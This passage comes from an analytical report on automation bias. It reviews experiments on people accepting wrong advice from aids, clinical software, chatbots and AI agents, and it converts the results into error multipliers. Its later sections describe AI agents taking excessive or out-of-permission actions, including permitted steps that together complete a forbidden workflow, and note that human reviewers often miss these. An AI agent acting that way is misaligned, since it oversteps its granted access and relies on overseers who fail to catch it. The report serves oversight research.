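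Time pressure may have had the opposite effect. The students had ten seconds to notice a gauge while they steered with a joystick, whereas someone reviewing a program can reread it and may have no other task to do at the same time. This advantage shrinks if her workload is heavy.

The risk ratio was probably inflated mainly because the gauges were always correct. Anyone who looked at them had the right answer, so students without the monitor hardly ever missed an event. A medical scan or a long program needs interpretation, and people often get it wrong unaided. When the unaided error rate is already high, automation can't multiply it by as much, even if the final error rate is just as bad.

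The students had ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake beyond course credit. But experienced professional pilots shut down engines in response to a false message, so it would be unwise to assume that experts are immune. The pooled pilot studies are also limited because they all used simulators, often with one pilot where an airliner would have two. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include accident reports, but found that in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots had eventually noticed the event. Some of the misses in the simulators might also have become late detections if the flights had lasted longer.

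The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites aviation and monitoring research as evidence about automated systems that did not use AI. Skitka's monitor, for instance, indicated which button students should press but gave no reasons. A language model can supply a paragraph of reasons for a wrong answer, and the 65% commission rate comes from people who saw no such reasons.

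## Error rates and pooled effects in clinical decision support

In experiments on clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about individual patients, participants tend to have higher unaided error rates than Skitka's students did. Wrong advice raises these rates further, though usually by a smaller factor than the 13.6 in the flight task.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on how often automation bias occurs, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the research found that decision support improved performance overall, but they warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Goddard's thesis describes the review in more detail. She started with 13,821 papers, kept 74 and pooled four that had high quality scores and similar methods. In these four experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect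 decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

### The four experiments behind the 26%

Three of the experiments tested physicians reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth, Sowan's, tested nurses checking infusion orders. Across all four, participants made 231 errors in 427 decisions (54%) with faulty computer output and 172 errors in 407 decisions (42%) without it.

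Tsai (2003) ran the experiment with the most decisions. Thirty physicians misread 93 of 180 ECGs when they saw a wrong computer interpretation and 78 of 180 when they saw none, so their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. The risk ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.48, so chance alone could explain the result. The calculation treats the 360 readings as independent, although they came from only 30 physicians. If readings by the same physician resemble one another, the true uncertainty could be larger.

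Tsai's experiment has only 34% of the weight in the pooled figure. The largest share, 43%, goes to Hillson (1995), which covered only 120 decisions. Goddard's method gives more weight to experiments that measure the risk ratio precisely, which is easier when errors are common. Hillson's physicians made errors on 40 of 57 cases (70%) without a computer report and on 55 of 63 (87%) with a wrong one. A group that is wrong 70% of the time can become wrong at most 1.43 times as often, so the experiment with the most weight had the least room for a large ratio. The odds ratio is about 2.9 for Hillson's experiment and 1.4 for Tsai's.

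The remaining ECG experiment, by Southern (2009), has a risk ratio of 1.57. Goddard reports 56 errors with the computer's interpretation and 49 without it in her text, but her plot shows 45 out of 112 and 25 out of 98. Since 56 and 49 are half of 112 and 98, they are probably the numbers of doctors in the two groups. The effect was much larger for one decision. Of the 56 doctors who saw the wrong interpretation, 17 recommended urgent revascularisation (a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart), compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it. That is a ratio of 3, but Goddard highlights it as the most significant difference in how the doctors chose to treat the patient, and the largest of several differences is often partly due to chance.

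A statistical test found no sign that the four experiments measured different effects, but with so few studies it could easily miss real differences. ECG reading accounts for 87% of the weight in the pooled estimate of 1.26. That figure is a reasonable estimate for physicians reading difficult ECGs between 1995 and 2009, but there is less reason to apply it to anything else.

The four studies of negative consultations that Goddard left out of the pooled estimate had rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11%. In Westbrook (2005), which had the 7% rate, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system. If the 7% is a share of all answers, the clinicians changed about a quarter of their initially correct answers to wrong ones (7/29), but corrected many more.

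### Missed dangers and false alerts in prescribing

David Lyell and colleagues measured omission and commission errors separately in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. One medicine on each patient's list was unsafe for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third it flagged the unsafe medicine. In the rest it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to double-check with a drug reference built into the system.

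Without alerts, students prescribed the unsafe medicine in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, but it rose to 78% when the system failed to flag the medicine. The risk ratio for omission errors is therefore about 1.6 compared with no alerts. Students wrongly left out the safe medicine in 7% of scenarios without alerts and in 64% with a false alert about it, a risk ratio of about 8.7.

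The paper reports 28.7% more omission errors, which is the difference in percentage points between 77.8% and 49.1%. Reading it as a relative increase would give a multiplier of 1.29 instead of 1.6.

The commission ratio also varies widely within the experiment. In simple scenarios without interruptions, 4 of 120 students left out the safe medicine on their own and 83 did so after a false alert, a ratio of about 21. In complex scenarios, which had longer histories and more medicines, 15 and 77 did, a ratio of about 5. The false alert misled students about equally often in both (69% and 64%), and the researchers found no significant effect of complexity on errors with or without alerts. The ratio of 21 is based on four unaided errors, so four more would have halved it.

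Applied to Lyell's data, the earlier inequality, q < (h0 − h1)/(h2 − h1), gives a limit of about 0.59 for unsafe medicines, so alerts would help these students as long as the system missed fewer than 59% of the dangers. For safe medicines, the limit is only about 0.04, because correct silence barely improved on having no alerts at all (5% errors against 7%, a difference that could be due to chance). That left almost no benefit to offset the harm of a false alert. Combining both kinds of error into one rate would hide the difference between the two limits.

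### Experience and explanations

In the experiment that Dratsch and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, radiologists first rated 10 mammograms for which every suggestion from the supposed AI was correct. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this set established the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

Moderate experience did little to protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% accurate when the suggestions were correct and 24.8% accurate when they were wrong, only slightly better than the inexperienced group. Inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions of too high a category more than the other two groups did, and were less confident in their own ratings.

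*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a comparison with unaided reading, which the mammography experiment lacks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating ("unremarkable") in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both conditions.

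If every higher rating counts as an error, the risk ratios are 2.1, 1.3 and 1.0. This definition is strict because it counts even a slight suspicion as an error. Thirty readings are too few to show that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were still wrong on 54.5% of mammograms after a wrong suggestion.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's output helps clinicians notice when it is wrong. They gave clinicians case vignettes with predictions from deliberately biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that explanations of the biased predictions brought no statistically significant improvement, and that the researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues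 expected ordinary clinical time pressure to make such errors worse, but noted that automation bias may benefit patients where the model performs well.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, mentions evidence that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below the unaided level, and correct advice increased "the probability of accurate decision-making by a factor of ten". A tenfold increase in probability would mean the professionals were right at most 10% of the time without help, so the factor is more likely an odds ratio. An analyst should check the original study before using the figure.

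### Estimates on a scale

In most of these tasks, people choose among separate answers, so they either accept the aid's answer or reject it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied a task in which people can shift their answer part of the way toward the aid's. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a real AI model. The model's cell detection was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

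An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. By this standard, 38 of 560 assessments (7%) were negative consultations, in which the AI's influence turned a right answer into a wrong one, while correct AI output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 29. But the AI also brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average. When they had no time limit, their mean error was 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on which outcome matters to the patient.

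Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the experts moved. Researchers on advice-taking measure this as the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true value is below 25%, this is also a negative consultation, even though she gave her own estimate equal weight. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Advice with this much influence changes the decision only in cases near the threshold, so a set of images with more borderline cases would probably have produced a rate higher than 7%.

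The experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the time limit (19 of 280 assessments in each condition), but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. The researchers reported this difference, based on only 19 cases in each condition, without a significance test. They did find that experts moved significantly further towards the AI under time pressure. More experienced experts moved less.

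No control group repeated the task without AI. Estimates made by eye two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 negative consultations. The researchers note that the 7% rate agrees with the earlier range of 6% to 11%, but each of these rates depends on how often the aid was wrong, so the agreement is less informative than it looks.

### Physicians with language models

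*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

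The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 76.1% and 90.5% of cases, which gives error rates of 23.9% and 9.5% and a risk ratio of 2.5. However, half of the first group's recommendations were sound. If those physicians also made errors on 9.5% of the sound cases, their error rate on the other three must have been about 38% to produce the average:

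(9.5% + 38.3%) / 2 = 23.9%

The risk ratio for a wrong recommendation would then be about 4. The assumption may be wrong in either direction, because a physician who notices one error may become more suspicious of the next recommendation, even if it is correct.

Physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably even larger than the average over everyone. That average may be the more relevant figure where consulting the AI is optional, but people whose job is to review an AI's output have to read it.

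The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect, because all the physicians had it. The sample is also small, and some participants may have dropped out, since the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with similar training. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 and again contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others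 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Qazi and colleagues describe the ratings as a nudge, but the ratings also gave physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong. The gain may therefore be due as much to a second opinion from other AI models as to more careful checking. Because both groups saw flawed recommendations, the result estimates how much the intervention helps but does not provide a risk ratio for wrong advice.

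Medical students show a similar mixture of benefit and harm. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after they used an AI chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 (14%) became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, so a student's sense of having learned from the AI was a poor sign that it had helped. The 14% is not comparable with the negative consultation rates above because it includes any drop in a student's score. The study again had no group that reconsidered the case without AI.

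Papers on language models also differ in what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so its rate is closer to h2 than to a rate of negative consultations.

### Uncorrected computer readings in practice

Physicians also miss software errors in real care, where, unlike in an experiment, patients can be hurt. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on the records of 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false for 89 patients, and physicians failed to correct it for 36 of them (40%). Twelve patients received inappropriate anticoagulant treatment as a result. *Black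 Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases.

Both figures estimate h2 directly from real patients, and both are below the 64% of students who followed false prescribing alerts. Qualified physicians responsible for real patients may check more carefully than students, or false rhythm diagnoses may be easier to recognise than false prescribing alerts. The Swedish study relied on patient records to determine whether a physician had corrected the software. Neither figure has a matching error rate for physicians reading the same ECGs without the software, so neither gives a risk ratio.

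### Why the risk ratios differ so much

The table gives error rates for the experiments that allow a comparison. The ratios in the ECG and infusion rows come from Goddard's analysis, and the others are calculated from the published rates.

| Experiment | Errors with wrong advice | Errors in comparison | Risk ratio | Compared with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ECGs, Hillson | 87% | 70% | 1.24 | No advice |
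| ECGs, Tsai | 52% | 43% | 1.19 | No advice |
| ECGs, Southern | 40% | 26% | 1.57 | No advice |
| Infusion orders, Sowan | 53% | 40% | 1.31 | Handwritten orders |
| The four above, pooled by Goddard | 54% | 42% | 1.26 | Mostly no advice |
| Prescribing, unsafe medicine missed | 78% | 49% | 1.59 | No alerts |
| Prescribing, unsafe medicine missed | 78% | 8% | 9.4 | Correct alerts |
| Prescribing, safe medicine left out | 64% | 7% | 8.7 | No alerts |
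| Prescribing, safe medicine left out | 64% | 5% | 12.1 | Correct alerts |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | Correct advice |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 75% | 19% | 4.0 | Correct advice |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 55% | 18% | 3.1 | Correct advice |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced | 77% | 37% | 2.1 | No advice |
| Aneurysms, moderately experienced | 53% | 40% | 1.33 | No advice |
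| Aneurysms, very experienced | 37% | 37% | 1.00 | No advice |
| Diagnosis with ChatGPT, half of the advice wrong | 24% | 10% | 2.5 | Correct advice |

Excluding the ChatGPT trial, in which half of the advice was right, people who received wrong advice made errors 37% to 87% of the time, a factor of about 2.4. The comparison error rates, without the wrong advice, ranged from 5% to 70%, a factor of about 13. The ratios therefore vary mostly because of how often people make errors without the wrong advice, and much less because of how strongly the advice misleads them.

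The choice of comparison explains part of this. The same 78% rate of missed medicines gives a ratio of 1.59 when compared with no alerts and 9.4 when compared with correct alerts, because correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made without them.

How much a faulty system can multiply errors also depends on the kind of error. Without alerts, students overlooked unsafe medicines about half of the time, so a system that failed to alert them could at most roughly double that error. Few would refuse a safe medicine without a prompt, so a false alert could multiply that error many times over. The revascularisation decision in Southern's experiment fits this pattern, since only 5 of the 49 doctors without the computer's suggestion made that recommendation.

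Goddard's ratio of 1.26 comes from people who were already wrong in 42% of their decisions. It is probably too low for a reviewer who seldom makes the error unaided and whose aid presents it as the right answer. The prescribing ratio of 8.7 fits that case better, but it comes from students with little experience of electronic prescribing. An analyst can't use either ratio as a multiplier without first accounting for differences in how often people make the error unaided.

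## Error rates when people check the output of recent AI systems

Like the physicians who used ChatGPT, people in other fields now check AI output that is longer than an alert or a score and often includes reasons. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how they respond to output that may be wrong.

### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

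In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale for each answer.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot raised the error rate from 54.2% to 68.5%, a risk ratio of 1.26. Goddard's pooled risk ratio for clinical decision support is also 1.26, and it also comes from people with a high unaided error rate.

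The 68.5% includes cases in which people didn't ask the chatbot, which they opened for only 53% of the puzzles on which it was faulty. When they opened it, they followed its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% is a better estimate of h2 for a reviewer who has to read the AI's output. It is less suitable for calculating a risk ratio, because people who asked for help may have found the puzzles harder than others did, and many would have given the same tempting answer on their own.

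Shaw defended the optional design in an interview for Dolan's article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026). He argued that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. This is a good reason to make consultation optional in a study of everyday use, but not in a study of mandatory review.

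Shaw and Nave report that a faulty chatbot multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.37, and so multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.7. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only 1.84. Shaw and Nave's statistical model allows for differences between people and between puzzles, and odds ratios from such models tend to be further from 1. Applying 2.7 to the average error rate of 54.2% would predict 76% errors instead of the observed 68.5%.

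People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (an average of 77%, compared with 65% for those without it), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has checked the output properly.

### Incentives and time pressure

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, a randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the others rejected 20.0%. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which provides a baseline:

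| Condition | Errors without the chatbot | Errors when the chatbot was faulty | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No incentives or feedback | 57.6% | 69.3% | 1.20 |
| Incentives with feedback | 35.8% | 54.5% | 1.52 |

Incentives with feedback reduced errors in both columns, but by a larger proportion when people worked alone, so the risk ratio rose. For motivated reviewers, the table therefore supports a smaller base probability and a multiplier at least as large as before. An analyst who saw only the rejection rates might choose a smaller multiplier. The ratios are imprecise because each baseline comes from one puzzle per person.

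The researchers always combined the incentives with feedback, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. The feedback may have mattered a lot, because it let people discover that the chatbot had misled them. Someone who approves a flawed program, by contrast, may not learn of the flaw for months, if ever.

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit raised the unaided error rate from 53.1% to 67.4%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it raised the error rate on faulty puzzles from 79.6% to 87.9%.

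These figures show what can go wrong when an analyst multiplies two performance-shaping factors. Time pressure alone multiplied errors by 1.27, and a faulty chatbot without time pressure multiplied them by 1.50. Together they would predict an error rate of

0.531 × 1.27 × 1.50 ≈ 1.01

which is impossible and well above the observed 87.9%. The 1.50 compares people who chose to use the chatbot with everyone's unaided answers, so it is only approximate, but a somewhat smaller value would still predict too many errors.

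### Court filings and an AI that makes its own mistakes

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to professional oversight. A default judgment is a court's decision in favour of a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, with up to ten minutes per case. The assistant's mistakes were ones it made itself, not errors planted for the study.

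Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong 7.3% of the time, students without it 11.6%, and students with it 6.3%. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time per requirement than those without it.

Worledge and colleagues don't give an overall percentage, but they report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so h2 was below 50%, much lower than the 79.8% in the puzzle experiment. Students without the assistant did slightly better on the same decisions, which suggests that the wrong recommendations did a little harm, with a risk ratio slightly above 1.

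The published accuracy figures also allow an estimate of how often students rejected good advice. Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 case reviews with seven requirements each). The assistant was wrong on about 104 of them, and the students who had it made about 90 errors. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, fewer than 52 of those remained, so the students must have made roughly 40 or more errors where the assistant was right. Review therefore removed a net total of only about 14 errors, and the researchers did not find a statistically significant advantage over the assistant alone.

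Missing a defect and rejecting a valid filing have different consequences. Across the 204 reviews, the filings failed to meet a requirement 89 times. Based on the published detection rates, students without the assistant missed 22 of these defects (25%) and students with it missed 14 (16%). Six of the eight additional defects caught with the assistant involved one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than the original complaint did. Most of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid filings, about 76 instead of 143. A claim that review stops defective filings should therefore rely on the 16% miss rate, which covers both cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong, rather than on the overall error rate of 6.3%.

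The students may also be a poor baseline for the court. In a sample of 92 cases, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 such cases they saw. The students had a checklist and ten minutes, whereas the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. An analyst who used the students' unaided error rate as the court's base probability would probably overestimate the reliability of the court's existing review.

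### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student exercise with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. The score supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system, and this was the only difference between the two groups. A list marked each part of the exercise as correct or incorrect, which implied a fair score of 8 for some teachers and 2 for others.

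The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. When the suggested score was too low, the average distance was 1.38 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from the AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the suggested score was too high, the average distance was 1.93 points with a colleague's suggestion and 1.81 with the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

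The 22% is an increase in distance, so it cannot be used as a risk ratio. An average of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher corrected half the mistake, or that half the teachers corrected all of it and the rest did nothing. If every teacher had either kept the low score or corrected it fully, 46% would have kept a colleague's score and 53% the AI's, a risk ratio of only about 1.14. To estimate a human error probability, an analyst would need to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure and count the teachers who exceeded it.

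No group graded the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment measures only the additional effect of the AI label, not the full effect of a wrong suggestion. The full effect may be considerable, since the averages were well above one point even though the list made the answer nearly obvious. Dolan notes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that the ambiguity of real grading could make teachers rely on AI more or judge more independently.

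Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect of low scores to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so the ratings are weak evidence of what caused the grades.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

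Older aids rarely gave reasons for their answers, so a separate multiplier for the effect of a persuasive explanation would be useful. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested a simple kind of explanation in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI that was right half the time. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

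On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.600 times. Each person received six wrong recommendations, so they abandoned a right answer in about 17% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The AI appears to have done more harm than good, although there was no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

Explanations were weakly correlated with negative consultations, at 0.105. Given the overall average and spread, this corresponds to about 1.14 negative consultations per person with explanations and 0.85 without, a ratio of 1.3. Chance could explain the difference.

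Matschak and colleagues focus more on how the effect might arise. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. Among people with the same level of trust and attributed responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent had fewer negative consultations. But the researchers randomised only the explanations and asked about these beliefs after the task, so people may have rated the AI more highly because they had followed it.

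A list of influential features shows a reviewer how the AI reached its answer, but doesn't necessarily help her check whether the answer is true. The citations in the court experiment did help with this, because students could open the filing at the relevant page. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced it. Their own experiment had no version of the assistant without citations, and the chatbot in the puzzle experiment always gave a rationale, so neither experiment measures how many times fluent reasons multiply the error rate.

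The effort of checking probably matters as much as the fluency. Skitka's students could discover that their monitor was wrong by glancing at a gauge, while the law students had to search filings averaging about 55 pages. A reviewer of a large program may not know where to look or what a correct version would be.

### AI-written code and the actions of AI agents

Published defect rates for AI-written code mostly measure the quality of the code, not how well reviewers catch its errors. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an article by Wessling in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests. It also cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. The first figure estimates q, the probability that the AI's output is wrong. The second may be closer to q·h2, where h2 is the probability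 that a reviewer misses an error, because developers may have reviewed some of the files before publishing them. Measuring h2 itself would require a test such as one with planted errors.

An *AI agent* carries out a series of actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files or sending emails, and may ask for permission first. Like acceptance rates for other aids, the approval rate for these requests does not show how many errors got through. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant faced 18 agent actions, 11 necessary for the task and 7 excessive. A perfect reviewer would approve only the 11 necessary actions (61%). Someone who approved 14 (78%) could have let through anywhere from three to all seven of the excessive actions, a miss rate of 43% to 100%. If only one action in 1,000 were excessive, a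 perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, almost the same rate as someone who approved everything without reading it.

Even the miss rate for single actions can be misleading. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. A reviewer who judges each step separately could approve both and make no error by that measure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an action. Two of its four interfaces presented the same facts, one chronologically and the other organised around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing their error rates isolates the effect of presentation.

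*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes an unaided baseline, which many studies of AI oversight lack. Participants completed eight tasks on their own and eight while overseeing Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, on web pages designed to manipulate users. They approved an action by letting a recording continue and objected by skipping ahead. The study therefore counted people who had stopped paying attention as approving, as would many real systems in which the agent proceeds unless someone intervenes.

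Better displays may not help people check AI output more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

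*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's final output doesn't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. This would give the reviewer many more decisions to make, most of them about harmless actions. The experiments on agents provide little evidence of how well people do this over a long period, because their sessions were short and, in the permission experiment, 39% of the actions were excessive.

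None of these experiments provides a usable error rate for professional reviewers of AI-written code, people who approve an agent's actions all day, or anyone checking long, open-ended work. An analyst could use the results for simpler tasks as a provisional range for h2, from below 50% for the court filings to about 80% for the puzzles. That range may be too low for a reviewer who rarely sees an error and would need hours to check the output properly.

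## Converting a study's effect size into a multiplier

None of these experiments took place in the workplace that an analyst has to assess, so the analyst must convert their results before using them. The conversion has five steps:

1. Recover the error counts or rates from what the study published.
2. Check that the study's comparison group and definition of failure match the base probability.
3. Choose the scale on which to assume that the effect stays the same.
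4. Apply the effect to the new base probability.
5. Widen the interval to allow for differences between the study and the workplace.

### Recovering the rates

Papers often report averages or accuracies instead of error counts. In the flight experiment, Skitka reports averages of 2.44 misses out of six with the monitor and 0.18 without it, which are error rates of 0.407 and 0.03. The test seemed to cover 64 students, but the test statistic and variance she reports fit about 79, so the 64 may be a misprint. If 39 students had the monitor and 40 did not, there were 95 misses in 234 opportunities with it and 7 in 240 without it, so the risk ratio of 13.6 depends on only seven unaided misses.

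Using counts also avoids rounding errors. The counts in Tsai's electrocardiogram study give a risk ratio of 1.19 and an odds ratio of 1.40, whereas the rounded rates of 43% and 52% give 1.21 and 1.44.

A more serious mistake is to divide accuracies instead of error rates. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018), a presentation by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, lists an experiment in which people detected targets with 72.6% accuracy when undisturbed and 80.3% when interrupted. The slide gives an error factor of 1.1, which is the ratio of the accuracies. The error rate fell from 27.4% to 19.7%, so the factor should be about 0.7.

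### Matching the baseline

The same slides show how much the comparison group matters. In a simulator study of icing, pilots let the aircraft reach the shaking that precedes a stall in 7.9% of cases when a status display gave accurate information, 20.6% when they had no such display, and 73.6% when the display was inaccurate. Xing and Chang compare the inaccurate display with the accurate one and get a factor of 9, but comparing it with no display gives a factor of 3.6. An analyst whose base probability is for pilots without the display needs to use the factor of 3.6.

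The definition of failure has to match too. If failure means an actual stall, the same study's rates are 18% with accurate information, 30% without the display and 89% with inaccurate information, so the two factors fall to about 5 (89/18) and 3 (89/30).

### Applying one result on different scales

The flight experiment gives a risk ratio of 13.6, an odds ratio of about 22 and a risk difference of 0.38. If p is the new base probability, the three predictions are:

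risk ratio: 13.6 × p

odds ratio: 22p / (1 − p + 22p)

risk difference: p + 0.38

A fourth scale is the share s of otherwise right decisions that wrong output turns wrong. If nobody corrects an error they would have made unaided, the earlier formula for h2, the error probability when the aid is wrong, becomes

h2 = p + (1 − p)·s

and the flight experiment gives s = (0.407 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or about 0.39. If some people do correct their errors, s measures the net effect.

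| Base probability | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Risk difference | Share s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.36 (impossible) | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 (as in the experiment) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Some methods cap any calculated probability above 1 at 1. CREAM (the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) does this, according to *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023). The cap produces a valid probability but hides that the ratio did not fit the new task. At a base probability of 0.1, it implies that the reviewer is certain to fail, which is a much stronger claim than the 0.45 to 0.71 from the other scales.

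The differences are smaller for the electrocardiogram study. At a base probability of 0.1, the predicted probability is 0.12 using its risk ratio, 0.13 using its odds ratio, 0.18 using its risk difference and 0.23 using its share (0.15). At a base probability of 0.001, the prediction is about 0.001 using either ratio, 0.08 using the risk difference and 0.15 using the share.

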